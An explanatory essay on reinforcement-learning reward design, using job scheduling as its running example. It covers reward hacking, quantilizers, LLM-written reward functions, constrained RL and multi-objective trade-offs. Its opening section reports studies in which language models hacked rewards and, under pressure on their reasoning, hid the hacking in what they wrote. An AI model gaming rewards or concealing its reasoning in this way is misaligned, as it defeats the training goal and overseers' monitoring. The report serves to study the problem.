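Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that rewards a computer can verify can be optimised for much longer than rewards from a model of people's preferences. When they trained on a preference model alone, in clinical counselling and creative writing, the model's score rose continuously but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Scheduling is fairly well suited to long optimisation by this standard, because software can calculate slowdown or lateness exactly. But exact calculation only removes measurement error, and rewarding low slowdown still favours short jobs even when slowdown is measured perfectly.

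Training pressure on what a model writes can hide a flaw without removing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates how such pressure affects the reasoning a model writes before answering, using a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's writing, while the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

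Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, so the model was probably cheating more while writing about it less. In a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning, the amount the model wrote about cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in such writing. The comparison doesn't show that the pressure also caused the 26% rise.

A model penalised for reasoning about reward hacking can either hack less or stop mentioning it. Similarly, if a factory scheduler could revise the due dates used to calculate its lateness penalty, it could reduce the penalty either by finishing jobs sooner or by moving the dates back. Penalising the reasoning also removes information that engineers could use to check whether the reward is working. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) proposed a framework for separating such effects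 by measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common.

### Limiting the optimisation

If a reward is safe to optimise only up to a point, designers can try to stop before that point instead of perfecting the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers that propose limiting optimisation power.

Stopping training early is the simplest version, and it suits scheduling because job logs contain the data for many metrics that the reward leaves out. An engineer training for low slowdown can calculate lateness and area-weighted response time for each saved version of the policy, and keep the last version before either gets worse. This works only for objectives that somebody has thought to measure. Because the 2022 experiments showed sudden shifts, the check is worth repeating whenever the network, the training time or the set of available actions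 grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the reward as circumstances change. In their recommendation example, rewarding revenue and engagement works until all four attributes equal 5, and stopping the machine or changing the reward at that point would preserve the whole gain. They prove that rewarding the attributes that currently matter most improves the real outcome up to a point, as long as the machine doesn't waste resources and the person updates the reward often enough. Without the assumption about waste, switching the machine off immediately gives the best guarantee.

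Baldo and colleagues built a similar practical system. A language model periodically reads the trained model's answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage. Training could then run longer and gave better results on outside tests. Google's finding is a reason for caution about where such penalties apply, although these target behaviour that a judge finds in the answers.

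Another option is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and Skalse and colleagues list among the alternatives to maximising a reward. It picks at random from the top fraction q of what a trusted policy would do. Suppose the trusted policy chooses evenly among the five schedules. Mean slowdown is then 6.24, and the long job is 0.6 hours late on average. Picking at random from the best 40% by slowdown means running three or four short jobs before the long one. Mean slowdown falls to 3.27 and average lateness rises to 1.5 hours, compared with 2.28 and 2 hours under full optimisation.

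No schedule becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy, so the expected amount of any harm, measured from zero upwards, can grow by a factor of at most 1/q. This holds even for harms nobody has thought to measure. For lateness the limit is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 hours, which the example reaches exactly. The guarantee makes mean slowdown about one point worse here, and it is only as good as the trusted policy. If that policy already leaves long jobs waiting for weeks, a limit of two and a half times the current harm gives their owners little protection.

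## Reward engineering by trial and error, by hand and by language model

Early stopping and quantilizers limit the damage from a flawed reward. Most engineers try to fix the reward instead. They write a reward function, train a policy on it, inspect the behaviour, then adjust the reward and retrain until the behaviour is acceptable. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Researchers behind eight papers on self-driving cars told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight papers had used trial and error.

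Each pass through the loop takes at least one training run, and an expert has to interpret the result. Random variation between runs can hide the effect of a change or be mistaken for one, and the engineer can raise a weight a lot without crossing a threshold like the 1.98 in the five-job example. The engineer also needs a way to judge the trained policy, whether a metric or an opinion, and the loop can only improve what that judgement covers.

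### 117 rewards for one factory floor

Wegmann, Gruenhag and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Production Planning and Control*, give an unusually full account of the trial-and-error loop. At the Technical University of Munich, they tried 117 reward functions on a scheduling problem from a company that builds special machinery. The company's shop floor has six modules of four fields each, and each machine occupies one, two or four fields until its installation and commissioning are finished. If there is no room when a machine arrives, it waits. The researchers wanted short waits and as many on-time deliveries as possible.

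The learning program works through a list of 30 orders and gives each one a place and a start date. If it chooses an occupied place, or a date before the machine arrives, the simulator rejects the choice and the program has to pick again. The training orders came from a database of 10,971 orders. The researchers then tested each policy on five fixed sets of 30 orders, producing ten schedules for each set.

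To decide what to vary, they collected the design choices that appear in published reward functions for production planning.

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| What to measure | Single orders, machines and other resources, the whole system, or a mixture |
| Timing | After every action, less often or only at the end, or both |
| Form | Separate steps or a continuous function |
| Curve | Polynomial (which includes a straight line) or exponential |
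| Range of values | Positive, negative or both |
| Rescaling | Yes or no |
| Forbidden actions | Penalise them, leave them out of the design, or mask them during a run |
| Missed targets | Penalise them or not |

These options allow 1,728 combinations, not counting numerical values such as the size of a penalty. Wegmann and colleagues therefore changed one choice at a time and kept the best reward for the next test. They couldn't test the last choice because the company's problem had no overall target.

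Their first reward gave 1 point to an order that started without waiting, 0.5 to one that waited up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nothing to the rest. Waits of 0.01 and 0.29 therefore earned the same reward. The researchers next tried continuous functions of the wait t, including 1 − t and (1 − t)². The squared version did best of these, and a cubed version did best of all 117.

| Reward | Average wait | Delivered on time |
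|---|---|---|
| Worst results in the published selection | 42.3 days | 13.5% |
| First attempt | 16.3 days | 42.7% |
| Squared | about 16 days | about 48% |
| Cubed | 12.8 days | 49.5% |

The gap between the worst and best results is 29.5 days of waiting, but the first attempt was within 3.5 days of the best. Avoiding a bad reward therefore mattered much more than perfecting a reasonable one. A 21% shorter wait might still be worth 116 more training runs to a factory. Some of that gain may be luck, though, because the researchers used the same five sets of orders to choose the best of 117 rewards and to report its results. They mention no repeated training runs and no final test on new orders.

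Blending in a reward at the end of the schedule lowered the policies' performance, and using only an end reward lowered it further, as expected given the credit-assignment problem. Widening the range of rewards from 0–1 to 0–16 also lowered performance. If that change simply multiplied every reward by 16, it can't have altered which policy was best, so it must have made training less effective.

Heavy penalties for forbidden actions had a strongly negative effect. The simulator already rejected those actions, so the penalties weren't needed to keep the schedules valid. Results may have worsened because the program learned to avoid the penalties by choosing distant start dates, when the floor was more likely to be empty, which meant longer waits.

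The best reward covered only waiting time, yet it also gave the best on-time delivery, so a reward with one objective doesn't always sacrifice the other. A machine's completion date is its arrival date plus its wait and its working time, so if it waits one day less, it is finished one day earlier. The two objectives can still conflict when machines compete for space, but much less directly than slowdown and lateness do in the five-job example.

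The researchers changed the program's inputs along with the reward, so this result doesn't show that rewarding short waits works better than rewarding punctuality. Policies rewarded for short waits received the waits of orders already scheduled, while policies rewarded for punctuality received the next order's due date and the previous order's delay. The most punctual policy was rewarded for short waits, so it didn't receive the next order's due date. If any of the punctuality rewards was simply the share of orders on time, training with that reward failed to find a policy that would have earned a higher return.

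The shape of the curve can also favour some orders over others. Under the squared reward, an uneven schedule can earn more than an even one with the same average wait. Two orders that wait 0 and 0.4 earn 1.36 in total, while two that each wait 0.2 earn 1.28. Neither the average wait nor the share delivered on time would show that a few customers were waiting very long.

Changing one factor at a time can miss useful combinations. In the dense version of the five-job reward, with a weight of 1 on lateness and a discount of 0.9 per hour, the best policy delivers the long job late. Raising the weight to 3 doesn't help, because at this discount it must exceed 3.34. Removing the discount alone doesn't help either, because the weight must still exceed 1.98. An engineer who tested each change separately would discard both, although together they get the job done on time.

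Wegmann and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and that they studied only one use case. They report high computing requirements and significant manual effort, both of which grow with the problem's complexity.

### Rewards that fit only one training set-up

A reward that has been adjusted many times may work well only with the algorithm and settings used to test it. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. They studied it in a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

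Each reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, training ten agents on each one under each setting. They ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones.

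Tau was only 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, so knowing which of two rewards did better at one discount factor barely helped predict which did better at the other. This may be partly because changing the discount factor can change which policy earns the most, as it did for the five jobs. Tau was also low between two learning rates, at 0.11, but the same explanation can't apply there because the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best.

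Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. In a test of 107 rewards written by people, five of the six pairs of algorithms had a tau between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth 0.25. One reward gave an average of 232,055 steps without hunger under one algorithm and 107 under another, out of a possible million. When the researchers repeated this comparison 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was real, but the first comparison exaggerated it, as often happens when researchers pick the most extreme result from a large set. The best of 117 factory rewards could look better than it is for the same reason.

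Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for this task in one-hour sessions. Most were graduate students, and people could qualify by having passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth. Participants chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and tried about four rewards on average. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain measure of success, but 97% of participants added shaping.

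For 53% of participants, the final reward failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout the best policy under that reward did worse than the best policy under the true measure. The rewards were valid 83% of the time when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% of the time when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only an easy layout would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Similarly, a scheduling weight can work on one queue and fail on the next.

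The usual mistake was to rate each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how the ratings would add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and 1 for being neither. The order looks sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to drink forever. An agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 at every step, while one that goes to eat loses a point for each step it spends hungry and thirsty on the way back. Only 30% of participants said anything that suggested they had considered how rewards accumulate.

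Booth and colleagues report that 68% of the participants they could assess had overfitted their rewards, but the criterion was easy to meet. Participants counted as overfitting if a reward they had tried and rejected beat their final choice by more than 20,000 steps, or 2% of the maximum, with at least one of three standard algorithms, even one they weren't using. The 53% who submitted invalid rewards are stronger evidence against trial and error, although both figures come from one artificial task.

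In scheduling, overfitting would force a team to retune its reward after upgrading its learning algorithm. Overfitting can also distort research, because if engineers adjust a reward until their own algorithm does well and then use the same reward to test a rival, the comparison favours their algorithm. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers also train the final policy for longer than the trial versions. The Riverraid experiment showed that longer training can expose a fault that shorter runs miss.

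### Checking a reward before training

Some faults in a reward function are visible without training a policy. Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for reward functions. They treat failing any of the first five as a problem with the reward and failing any of the last three as a warning. The table gives examples of the checks applied to scheduling.

| What to look for | Example in scheduling |
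|---|---|
| Shaping that may change the best policy | A bonus for starting late jobs, which a scheduler could collect again by pausing and restarting them |
| Rankings that people would reject | A penalty on waiting jobs that favours a longer makespan when the operator wants a short one |
| Too much tolerance of risk | A lateness weight that makes a 66% risk of missing a deadline acceptable |
| Loopholes that a program can learn | Postponing large jobs until a fixed-length episode ends |
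| Missing objectives | A makespan reward that ignores due dates |
| Outcomes counted twice | Separate penalties for waiting time and response time, which includes the wait |
| Trial-and-error design | Raising a weight until one test queue looks right |
| An incomplete description | Publishing a lateness weight without saying whether it applies to hours or minutes |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. They were confident that 13 of the 19 used reward shaping, such as rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising lane changes. The lane-change penalty could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the eight shaping papers they examined in detail, none separated the shaping from the true reward or guaranteed, as potential-based shaping does, that the best policy would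 stay the same.

All ten papers examined in detail left out at least one objective that the researchers considered necessary, a judgement they admit is subjective. Only one paper fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

For several of the checks, a designer only has to write down two or three outcomes and calculate their returns. For the five jobs, a few minutes of arithmetic shows that the late schedule has the higher return at a lateness weight of 1, so an operator who wants the long job finished on time can skip a training run at that weight.

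However, designers can only compare outcomes they have thought of, and training sometimes produces others. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards, and they suggest that trial and error had probably already caught any. They accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, or when designers revise their understanding of what people want after watching a policy. They object to changing the definition of the task just because an algorithm learns the new version more easily.

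### Language models that write rewards

Language models can now do much of the writing and adjusting of reward functions. Later work usually starts from *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a system that prompted GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, with a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions at a time as computer code. The system trained a policy on each, scored the policies with the benchmark's measure of success, and sent the best reward function back to GPT-4 to improve.

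GPT-4 received that reward along with a text summary of how the score and each term of the reward had changed during training. A term that stayed flat, for example, might need a different scale. GPT-4 responded by changing numbers, altering the shape of a term or adding new terms, much as human engineers do. Leaving the details on individual terms out of the summary lowered the average result by 28.6% on one group of tasks.

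Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks. That figure appears to include ties, since in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the expert rewards on 24 of the 29. The training settings had been chosen to suit the expert rewards, which makes the result more impressive. But each search ran five rounds of 16 candidates, and the researchers repeated it five times, so each task took 400 training runs. This was practical because the robot simulator ran on graphics processors and could speed up training by as much as a thousand times. A detailed factory simulation may be much slower.

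*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in Eureka's search. Eureka builds each round on the best reward from the previous round, so one poor round can lose a good design. R2E keeps the five best rewards found so far. It also prompts the language model in three ways, asking for unfamiliar ideas, small changes that make training steadier, or combinations of two successful rewards. Early rounds are mostly for new ideas, and the last round is only for refinements and combinations.

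Chang and colleagues tested R2E on 14 robot tasks and report that it had the best average result on every one. They scored six of the tasks on a scale where a simple success signal gets 0 and the expert reward gets 1. With Qwen3-Max as the language model for both methods, R2E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46. One task, in which a robot arm works on a cabinet, accounts for more than half of R2E's total because the expert reward barely worked there. On the other five tasks, R2E averages about 1.36 and Eureka about 1.13, so R2E still leads, but its typical advantage over the expert reward is much smaller than the six-task average suggests.

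The automated loop saves expert time more than computing time. An R2E search trained 80 policies and took between 46 minutes and 12 hours on four graphics cards. The language model cost less than 1 yuan, or about $0.14, per task. Extra training runs kept improving the results. On a pen-handling task, the success rate rose from 39% after 16 candidates to 90% after 80 and 95% after 120. Because these searches train every candidate with one algorithm and fixed settings, they can also overfit in the way Booth and colleagues describe, and can do so faster than trial and error by hand.

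The evidence from scheduling is thinner and more mixed. *Learning Distributed Scheduling via LLM-Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues) adds a language model to a learning scheduler for jobs spread across several factories, and cites simple handcrafted rewards as one weakness of earlier systems. *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (Li, 2026) instead tested using a language model to change the reward weights during training. The task was to divide a satellite's bandwidth among 19 beams. The reward combined data rate, outages, switching, queue overflow and fairness, and a separate program adjusted the five weights whenever the pattern of demand changed.

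On familiar patterns, fixed weights gave a data rate of 331 megabits per second, hand-written rules 343 and a small neural network 358. Those differences mean little, because each method had only three training runs and the results varied widely between runs. A fine-tuned language model reached only 192 on familiar patterns and 45 on unfamiliar ones, where the small network reached 325. Li attributes the failure to weights that kept changing. The learning program estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and every change of weights makes those estimates outdated.

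In another of Li's tests, nearly constant weights reached 342, while weights tuned to each pattern but changed often reached 103. Li concludes that steadiness matters more than the quality of the weights. But the weights themselves also differed, since the penalty on switching never exceeded 0.042 in the steady version and reached 0.96 in the other. Holding the tuned weights fixed would have tested steadiness more directly. The language model was also small, at four billion parameters, and a larger one might be more consistent. Eureka and R2E avoid the inconsistency by keeping each reward fixed while a policy trains on it.

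### What the selection score leaves out

These systems might seem to make manual tuning unnecessary. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) states the problem they try to solve as

r* = arg max F(T(r))

Here r is a candidate reward, T(r) is the policy that training produces from it, and F is the function that scores the finished policy. The search is for the reward whose policy scores highest on F. If F leaves out something people care about, the search may choose a reward whose policy does badly on it.

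Suppose an automated search for the five-job machine uses mean slowdown as its score, and the operator's true objective puts a weight of 3 on each hour of lateness. The language model proposes that objective as one reward and a version with a weight of 1 as another. If training works, the correct reward produces the on-time schedule, with a mean slowdown of 6.24, and the other produces the late schedule, with a mean slowdown of 2.28. Because the late schedule has the lower mean slowdown, the search discards the correct reward and bases its next round on the wrong one.

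Adding lateness to the score would fix this, but somebody would have to choose its weight, and any weight below 1.98 gives the same wrong answer. This moves the decision from the reward to the score, which can still be an improvement because no program has to learn from the score step by step. In the Munich study, rewards given only at the end of a schedule trained poor policies, but the average wait and the share delivered on time worked well for comparing finished policies. Automation can therefore take over making a reward easy to learn from, but people still have to decide what counts as a good schedule.

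Ma and colleagues similarly note that the benchmark score used with Eureka may not fully match what people want. In one experiment, they replaced the automatic feedback with comments from a person who watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to improve. They then showed 20 people videos of the resulting runner and of one trained with Eureka's original best reward. A large majority preferred the runner shaped by human comments, which was slightly slower but had a safer, more stable gait.

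Asking a language model to choose the reward doesn't remove the trade-off either. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a public health scheduling problem. The Indian charity ARMMAN sends health information to mothers by automated voice message, and its health workers can phone a limited number of mothers each week to keep them engaged. The simulations had 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week. A language model wrote reward functions for requests such as giving priority to both older and low-income mothers.

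When a language model also chose among the rewards, it sometimes strongly favoured one group, or picked a reward when another was better for both groups. Verma and colleagues replaced this step with a calculation in which a simulator scores each reward separately for each request, and a rule selected by the user combines the scores. Suppose one reward improves the two groups' results by 9% and 1%, and another improves both by 4%. Adding the scores selects the first reward, while comparing only the smaller improvements selects the second.

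The explicit calculation also handled side effects better. Asking the language model to avoid shifting benefits between other groups of mothers reduced the priority groups' gain from 6.8% to −0.3% and barely reduced the shifts. With the calculation, the same request left a gain of 15.4% and cut the shifts by about two-thirds. These results rely partly on invented data about how mothers respond to calls, because real calls were too rare to measure the effect well. The user still has to list the side effects that matter and choose between maximizing the total benefit and distributing it most evenly.

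## Limits, priorities and ranges of trade-offs in place of fixed weights

A weighted sum cannot select some trade-offs, however well an engineer or a language model tunes the weights. Suppose three schedules score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives, where higher is better. With a weight of w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, their weighted sums are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). At least one of the two extreme schedules always scores 5 or more, so the balanced one is never chosen.

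A schedule is *Pareto-optimal* if no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All three schedules are Pareto-optimal, and the set of all such schedules is the *Pareto front*. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that no linear weighting favours solutions where the front curves inwards, as it does at (4, 4). In the five-job example the front is a straight line, so the schedule that is one hour late can tie with its neighbours for the best weighted total but never beat them all.

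Choosing at random doesn't improve a weighted sum either. As *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) explains, a random mixture scores only the average of its parts' scores under fixed weights, so some single choice is always at least as good.

### Average outcomes and single outcomes

A scheduler that alternates between the two extreme schedules averages (5, 5), which beats the balanced scheduler's (4, 4) on both objectives, but each schedule it produces scores zero on one objective. If the operator cares about the lower of the two scores, the alternating scheduler gets 5 when its scores are averaged first but 0 when each schedule is judged separately, while the balanced scheduler gets 4 either way.

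Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, write the two standards as

u(E[G]) and E[u(G)]

Here G is the list of returns, one for each objective, E is the average over episodes, and u is a utility function that turns G into a single number. The first expression is the utility of the average outcome, and the second is the average utility across outcomes. They are equal if u is a weighted sum, so a designer who uses weights never has to choose between them. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (Ding, 2022) describes the choice as one between doing well over many runs and doing well within each run. For example, a supercomputer's electricity bill depends on the average over many runs, but the owner of a late job cares about how late that job is.

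Mertens and colleagues illustrate the difference with a monthly work schedule. Each day, three workers of different skill divide three tasks that expose them to different amounts of a toxic substance. The monthly utility gives each worker a score that is close to 1 for doses well below 400, 0.5 at 400, and close to 0 for doses well above it. A program trained on the utility of average doses protected the two more skilled workers but left the third far over the limit of 400, while a program trained on the utility of each month kept all three near it.

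These results are weaker evidence than they look, because each standard had its own training algorithm and only three training runs. By the paper's formula, keeping everyone near 400 scores about 1.5 out of 3, while always giving the least skilled worker the most toxic task scores about 1.9, even when each month counts separately. The second program therefore seems to have missed its best policy, the one that harms the third worker. That policy scores well because the utility hardly changes once a worker is far over the limit. Mertens and colleagues take the harm to the third worker as a sign that the employer needs more staff or better protection.

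### Limits enforced by a multiplier

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer sets a limit instead of a weight. The program maximises one objective while keeping the average of some cost, such as hours late, at or below a number d. Roy describes a common way to do this. Training uses the main reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is a multiplier that starts low. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the average cost C and updates the multiplier:

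new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − d))

The step size η is a small positive number. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit, falls when there is room to spare, and never goes below zero.

For the five jobs, let the main reward be minus the mean slowdown and allow no lateness, so d is 0. Suppose η is 0.1 and each round finds the best policy for the current λ. While λ is below the threshold of 1.98, the best policy runs all four short jobs first and makes the long job two hours late, so λ rises by 0.2 per round. After ten rounds λ reaches 2.0, and the on-time schedule becomes best. Lateness is then zero, so λ stops rising.

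If the long job takes 20 hours and is due at hour 22, the same rule raises λ to 4.0 in twenty rounds, just past the threshold of 3.99. The weight of 3 that worked for the ten-hour job fails here, but the limit of zero works for both because training finds the multiplier. The training queues must include 20-hour jobs, though. If they contained only ten-hour jobs, λ would stop at 2.0 and the policy might handle a 20-hour job badly.

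If no schedule can meet a limit, such as a deadline of hour 9 for the ten-hour job, the multiplier never stops rising. Roy tested this with a simulated agent that was never allowed to touch the ground. The multiplier kept growing until training broke down, and the agent didn't recover when a feasible limit replaced the impossible one. Training stayed stable when Roy rescaled the multipliers and the weight on the main reward so that they always added up to 1. But an impossible limit can then take almost all the weight and leave very little for the main task.

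Limits on averages can also make training unstable or require a random policy. Suppose the operator allows the long job to be one hour late on average. The best schedule makes the job two hours late when λ is below 1.98, so λ rises, and finishes it on time when λ is above 1.98, so λ falls. Training can therefore swing between the two schedules, and the final policy may depend on when training stops. If the allowance is half an hour, only a random policy can use all of it, for example by making the job two hours late a quarter of the time. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the general point that a limit may require a random policy, whereas a single reward always has a best policy that isn't random.

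An average limit can also allow all the lateness to fall on one group. Suppose half the queues contain a ten-hour job, half contain a 20-hour job, and the limit on average lateness is one hour. Any λ between 1.98 and 3.99 makes every 20-hour job two hours late and every ten-hour job punctual, which meets the limit exactly. This also gives the lowest slowdown possible within the limit, because each hour of lateness saves more slowdown in the queues with 20-hour jobs. A separate limit for each kind of job would prevent this imbalance.

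A limit on an average score does not make the balanced schedule at (4, 4) optimal either. If the second score must average at least 4, choosing (10, 0) 60% of the time and (0, 10) the rest of the time gives an average of (6, 4), which is better than (4, 4) on the first objective and equal on the second.

A limit can control single outcomes only if the cost counts them. Roy recommends costs that equal 1 when a particular event happens and 0 otherwise, so that the limit is how often the event may happen. For the five jobs, the event could be "more than one hour late", with a limit of zero. Once λ passes 1.98, the one-hour-late schedule alone scores highest, which no weight on hours late could achieve. It scores −4.26, compared with −6.24 for the on-time schedule and −2.28 − λ for the two-hour-late schedule.

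Roy compared limits with hand-set weights in a simulated arena where an agent had to reach a goal. The agent also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. Roy tried seven penalty weights for each requirement. With the first two requirements, only 2 of the 49 weight combinations produced a policy that met both and still navigated well. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did.

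With multipliers instead, the agent solved the task and met the limit when it faced only one. With five limits, it met them all but stopped trying to reach the goal. Roy fixed this by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The multiplier for this requirement gave the agent a reason to break other limits early in training while it learned the task. The agent learned much faster when this multiplier also increased the weight on the dense reward for moving towards the goal. The method later worked with four limits on a larger map with buildings and uneven ground.

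This is good evidence that limits are easier to specify than weights. However, each weight combination got only 3 million training steps, compared with 10 million for the agents with five limits, so some of the 343 failures might have succeeded with more training.

### Strict priorities

A designer who can't say how much slowdown an hour of lateness is worth may still know that deadlines come first. A *lexicographic* ordering compares policies on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. With lateness first and slowdown second, the best schedule for the five jobs runs two short jobs before the long one, because it has the lowest mean slowdown of the three on-time schedules. The same ordering also works for the 20-hour job.

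But strict priorities can be too strict. Like a very large weight, they delay all four short jobs even when the long job would miss its deadline anyway. Exact ties are also rare when a program estimates returns from noisy simulations, so the second objective might rarely affect the choice. A common compromise is to improve the first objective only until it reaches a chosen level and then improve the second, but this again requires someone to set a limit.

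Turning priorities into a single reward is easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a system that trains a language model to write research ideas and checks each idea against nine yes-or-no items, five of them primary. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets. This rule is meant to keep secondary items from distracting the model once it has nearly met the primary ones.

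As printed, the formula can do the opposite. An idea that meets all nine items scores 5, while one that meets only three primary items and all four secondary items scores 7. Giving five points for each primary item and one for each secondary item would preserve the priority, because all four secondary items together would be worth less than one primary item.

Large weights like these work when outcomes are certain but not when they depend on chance. As in the earlier example of an uncertain deadline, ruling out a smaller risk takes a larger weight, and no weight is large enough for every probability. A strict priority on lateness rules out any avoidable risk of it, however small. It ranks always running the long job first (mean slowdown 10.2) above a policy that uses the best on-time schedule 99% of the time and is two hours late otherwise (mean slowdown about 6.2). Most operators would probably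 accept that 1% risk to cut slowdown by 40%.

### Policies that take the trade-off as an input

Operators sometimes can't choose a trade-off before training because their needs change from week to week. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), which studies humanoid robots, describes a policy of the form

π(action | state, w)

where w is a list of weights that the policy receives along with the state. Training covers many different values of w, and a user can later change the behaviour by changing w, without retraining.

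*The Operable Pareto Front* (2026) applies this idea to scheduling computing tasks on drones, with weights on time and energy. It notes that the achievable trade-offs have limits, and that asking for something beyond them doesn't make the behaviour more extreme. There can also be gaps between those limits. In the five-job example, an operator who wanted the long job one hour late couldn't get that schedule by changing w.

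Roy's thesis tests this weakness on programs that design molecules. One program received weights on the objectives, while the other received a target region, such as "about equal on both objectives", and earned nothing for molecules outside it. When the Pareto front curved inwards, the program with weights produced mostly extreme molecules, while the one with target regions covered the whole range. The correlation between the requested trade-off and the result was 0.83 with weights and 0.93 with regions. With four objectives, it was 0.61 and 0.89.

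A drawback of target regions is that a program learns little from a target it can't reach. Roy added a component that learns which targets are infeasible and selects them less often during training. The program with weights also found a few balanced molecules, probably because it samples molecules in proportion to their reward instead of always choosing the best. On some two-objective tests, it came slightly closer to the Pareto front overall.

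Satellite scheduling needs adjustable trade-offs because an operator may want more images one day and lower energy use the next. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Evolutionary Policy Optimization*, built a scheduler with adjustable weights on the value of the observations, energy saving and an even workload. The operator sets the weights before each run, rather than giving them as input to a single trained policy. An evolutionary search then looks for a new schedule, while a small learning program selects the type of each search step.

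Wang and colleagues tested the new method on six scenarios with 100 to 350 observation tasks and 5 to 12 satellites. Its weighted score was 8% to 14% higher than that of the best competing method, which also used reinforcement learning. Both methods could evaluate 10,000 schedules per run, but the new method took 17% to 34% longer, between 35 seconds and two minutes. That is fast enough for planning a day ahead, so rerunning the search may be more practical than training one policy for every possible set of weights.

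The new method also scored highest under the other weights that the researchers tried, but this does not show that changing a weight gives operators the trade-off they expect. Because the score is still a weighted sum, the method may be unable to find some balanced schedules, whatever the weights.

### Learning the weights from percentage improvement

A learning program can also choose the weights. In *Learning to Score*, Asenov, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this for a cluster that runs small programs on demand. The cluster's scheduler rates each machine with eight scoring functions, which favour, for example, machines that are already busy or can download the necessary data quickly. It adds up the ratings and sends the job to the machine with the highest total. Most schedulers of this kind weight the functions equally because tuning the weights takes expertise and many test runs.

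The learning program gets five attempts at each cluster and workload, starting with the default weights. Its only reward comes after the last attempt:

reward = (best score − default score) / default score

This puts easy and difficult workloads on a similar scale, as the relative rewards in the backfilling system and *SchedInspector* do. Since only the best attempt counts, the program can try unusual weights without hurting its result. That works well in a simulator, but on a live cluster users would suffer through the bad attempts.

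On average, the learned weights scored 33% higher than the fixed ones on clusters and workloads similar to those in training, and 20% higher on unfamiliar ones. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of learning, because the default weights are always tried first, so even a random search could never end up scoring lower than they do. On the unfamiliar set-ups, the learned search beat the best alternative search method by 6%, which is a fairer measure of what the learning adds.

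As with automated reward searches, the designers still have to choose the score. Asenov and colleagues' score gives equal weight to running time, queueing time and the share of requests that succeed. The method is an improvement because it replaces eight weights that are hard to interpret with three that apply to results people care about.

### Can a single reward express any goal?

The limits of weighted sums are part of a wider dispute. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising a reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence and abilities such as perception, language and social skill. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other animals from stealing them. Silver and colleagues add that a single number can represent many kinds of goals, including weighted combinations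 of objectives and aversion to risk.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that rewards need to be vectors, with a separate entry for each objective, rather than single numbers. They argue that weighted combinations miss solutions where the Pareto front curves inwards, and that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. They also argue that a single reward is a special case of a vector reward, with only one entry. They accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as knowledge and imitation.

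The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues mainly ask which abilities arise from pursuing some reward, and they think many different rewards could produce similar abilities. They distinguish this from the *reward hypothesis*, the older claim that rewards can represent all goals. An engineer designing a scheduler needs something closer to the older claim to hold, because a highly capable scheduler is no use if it pursues the wrong goal.

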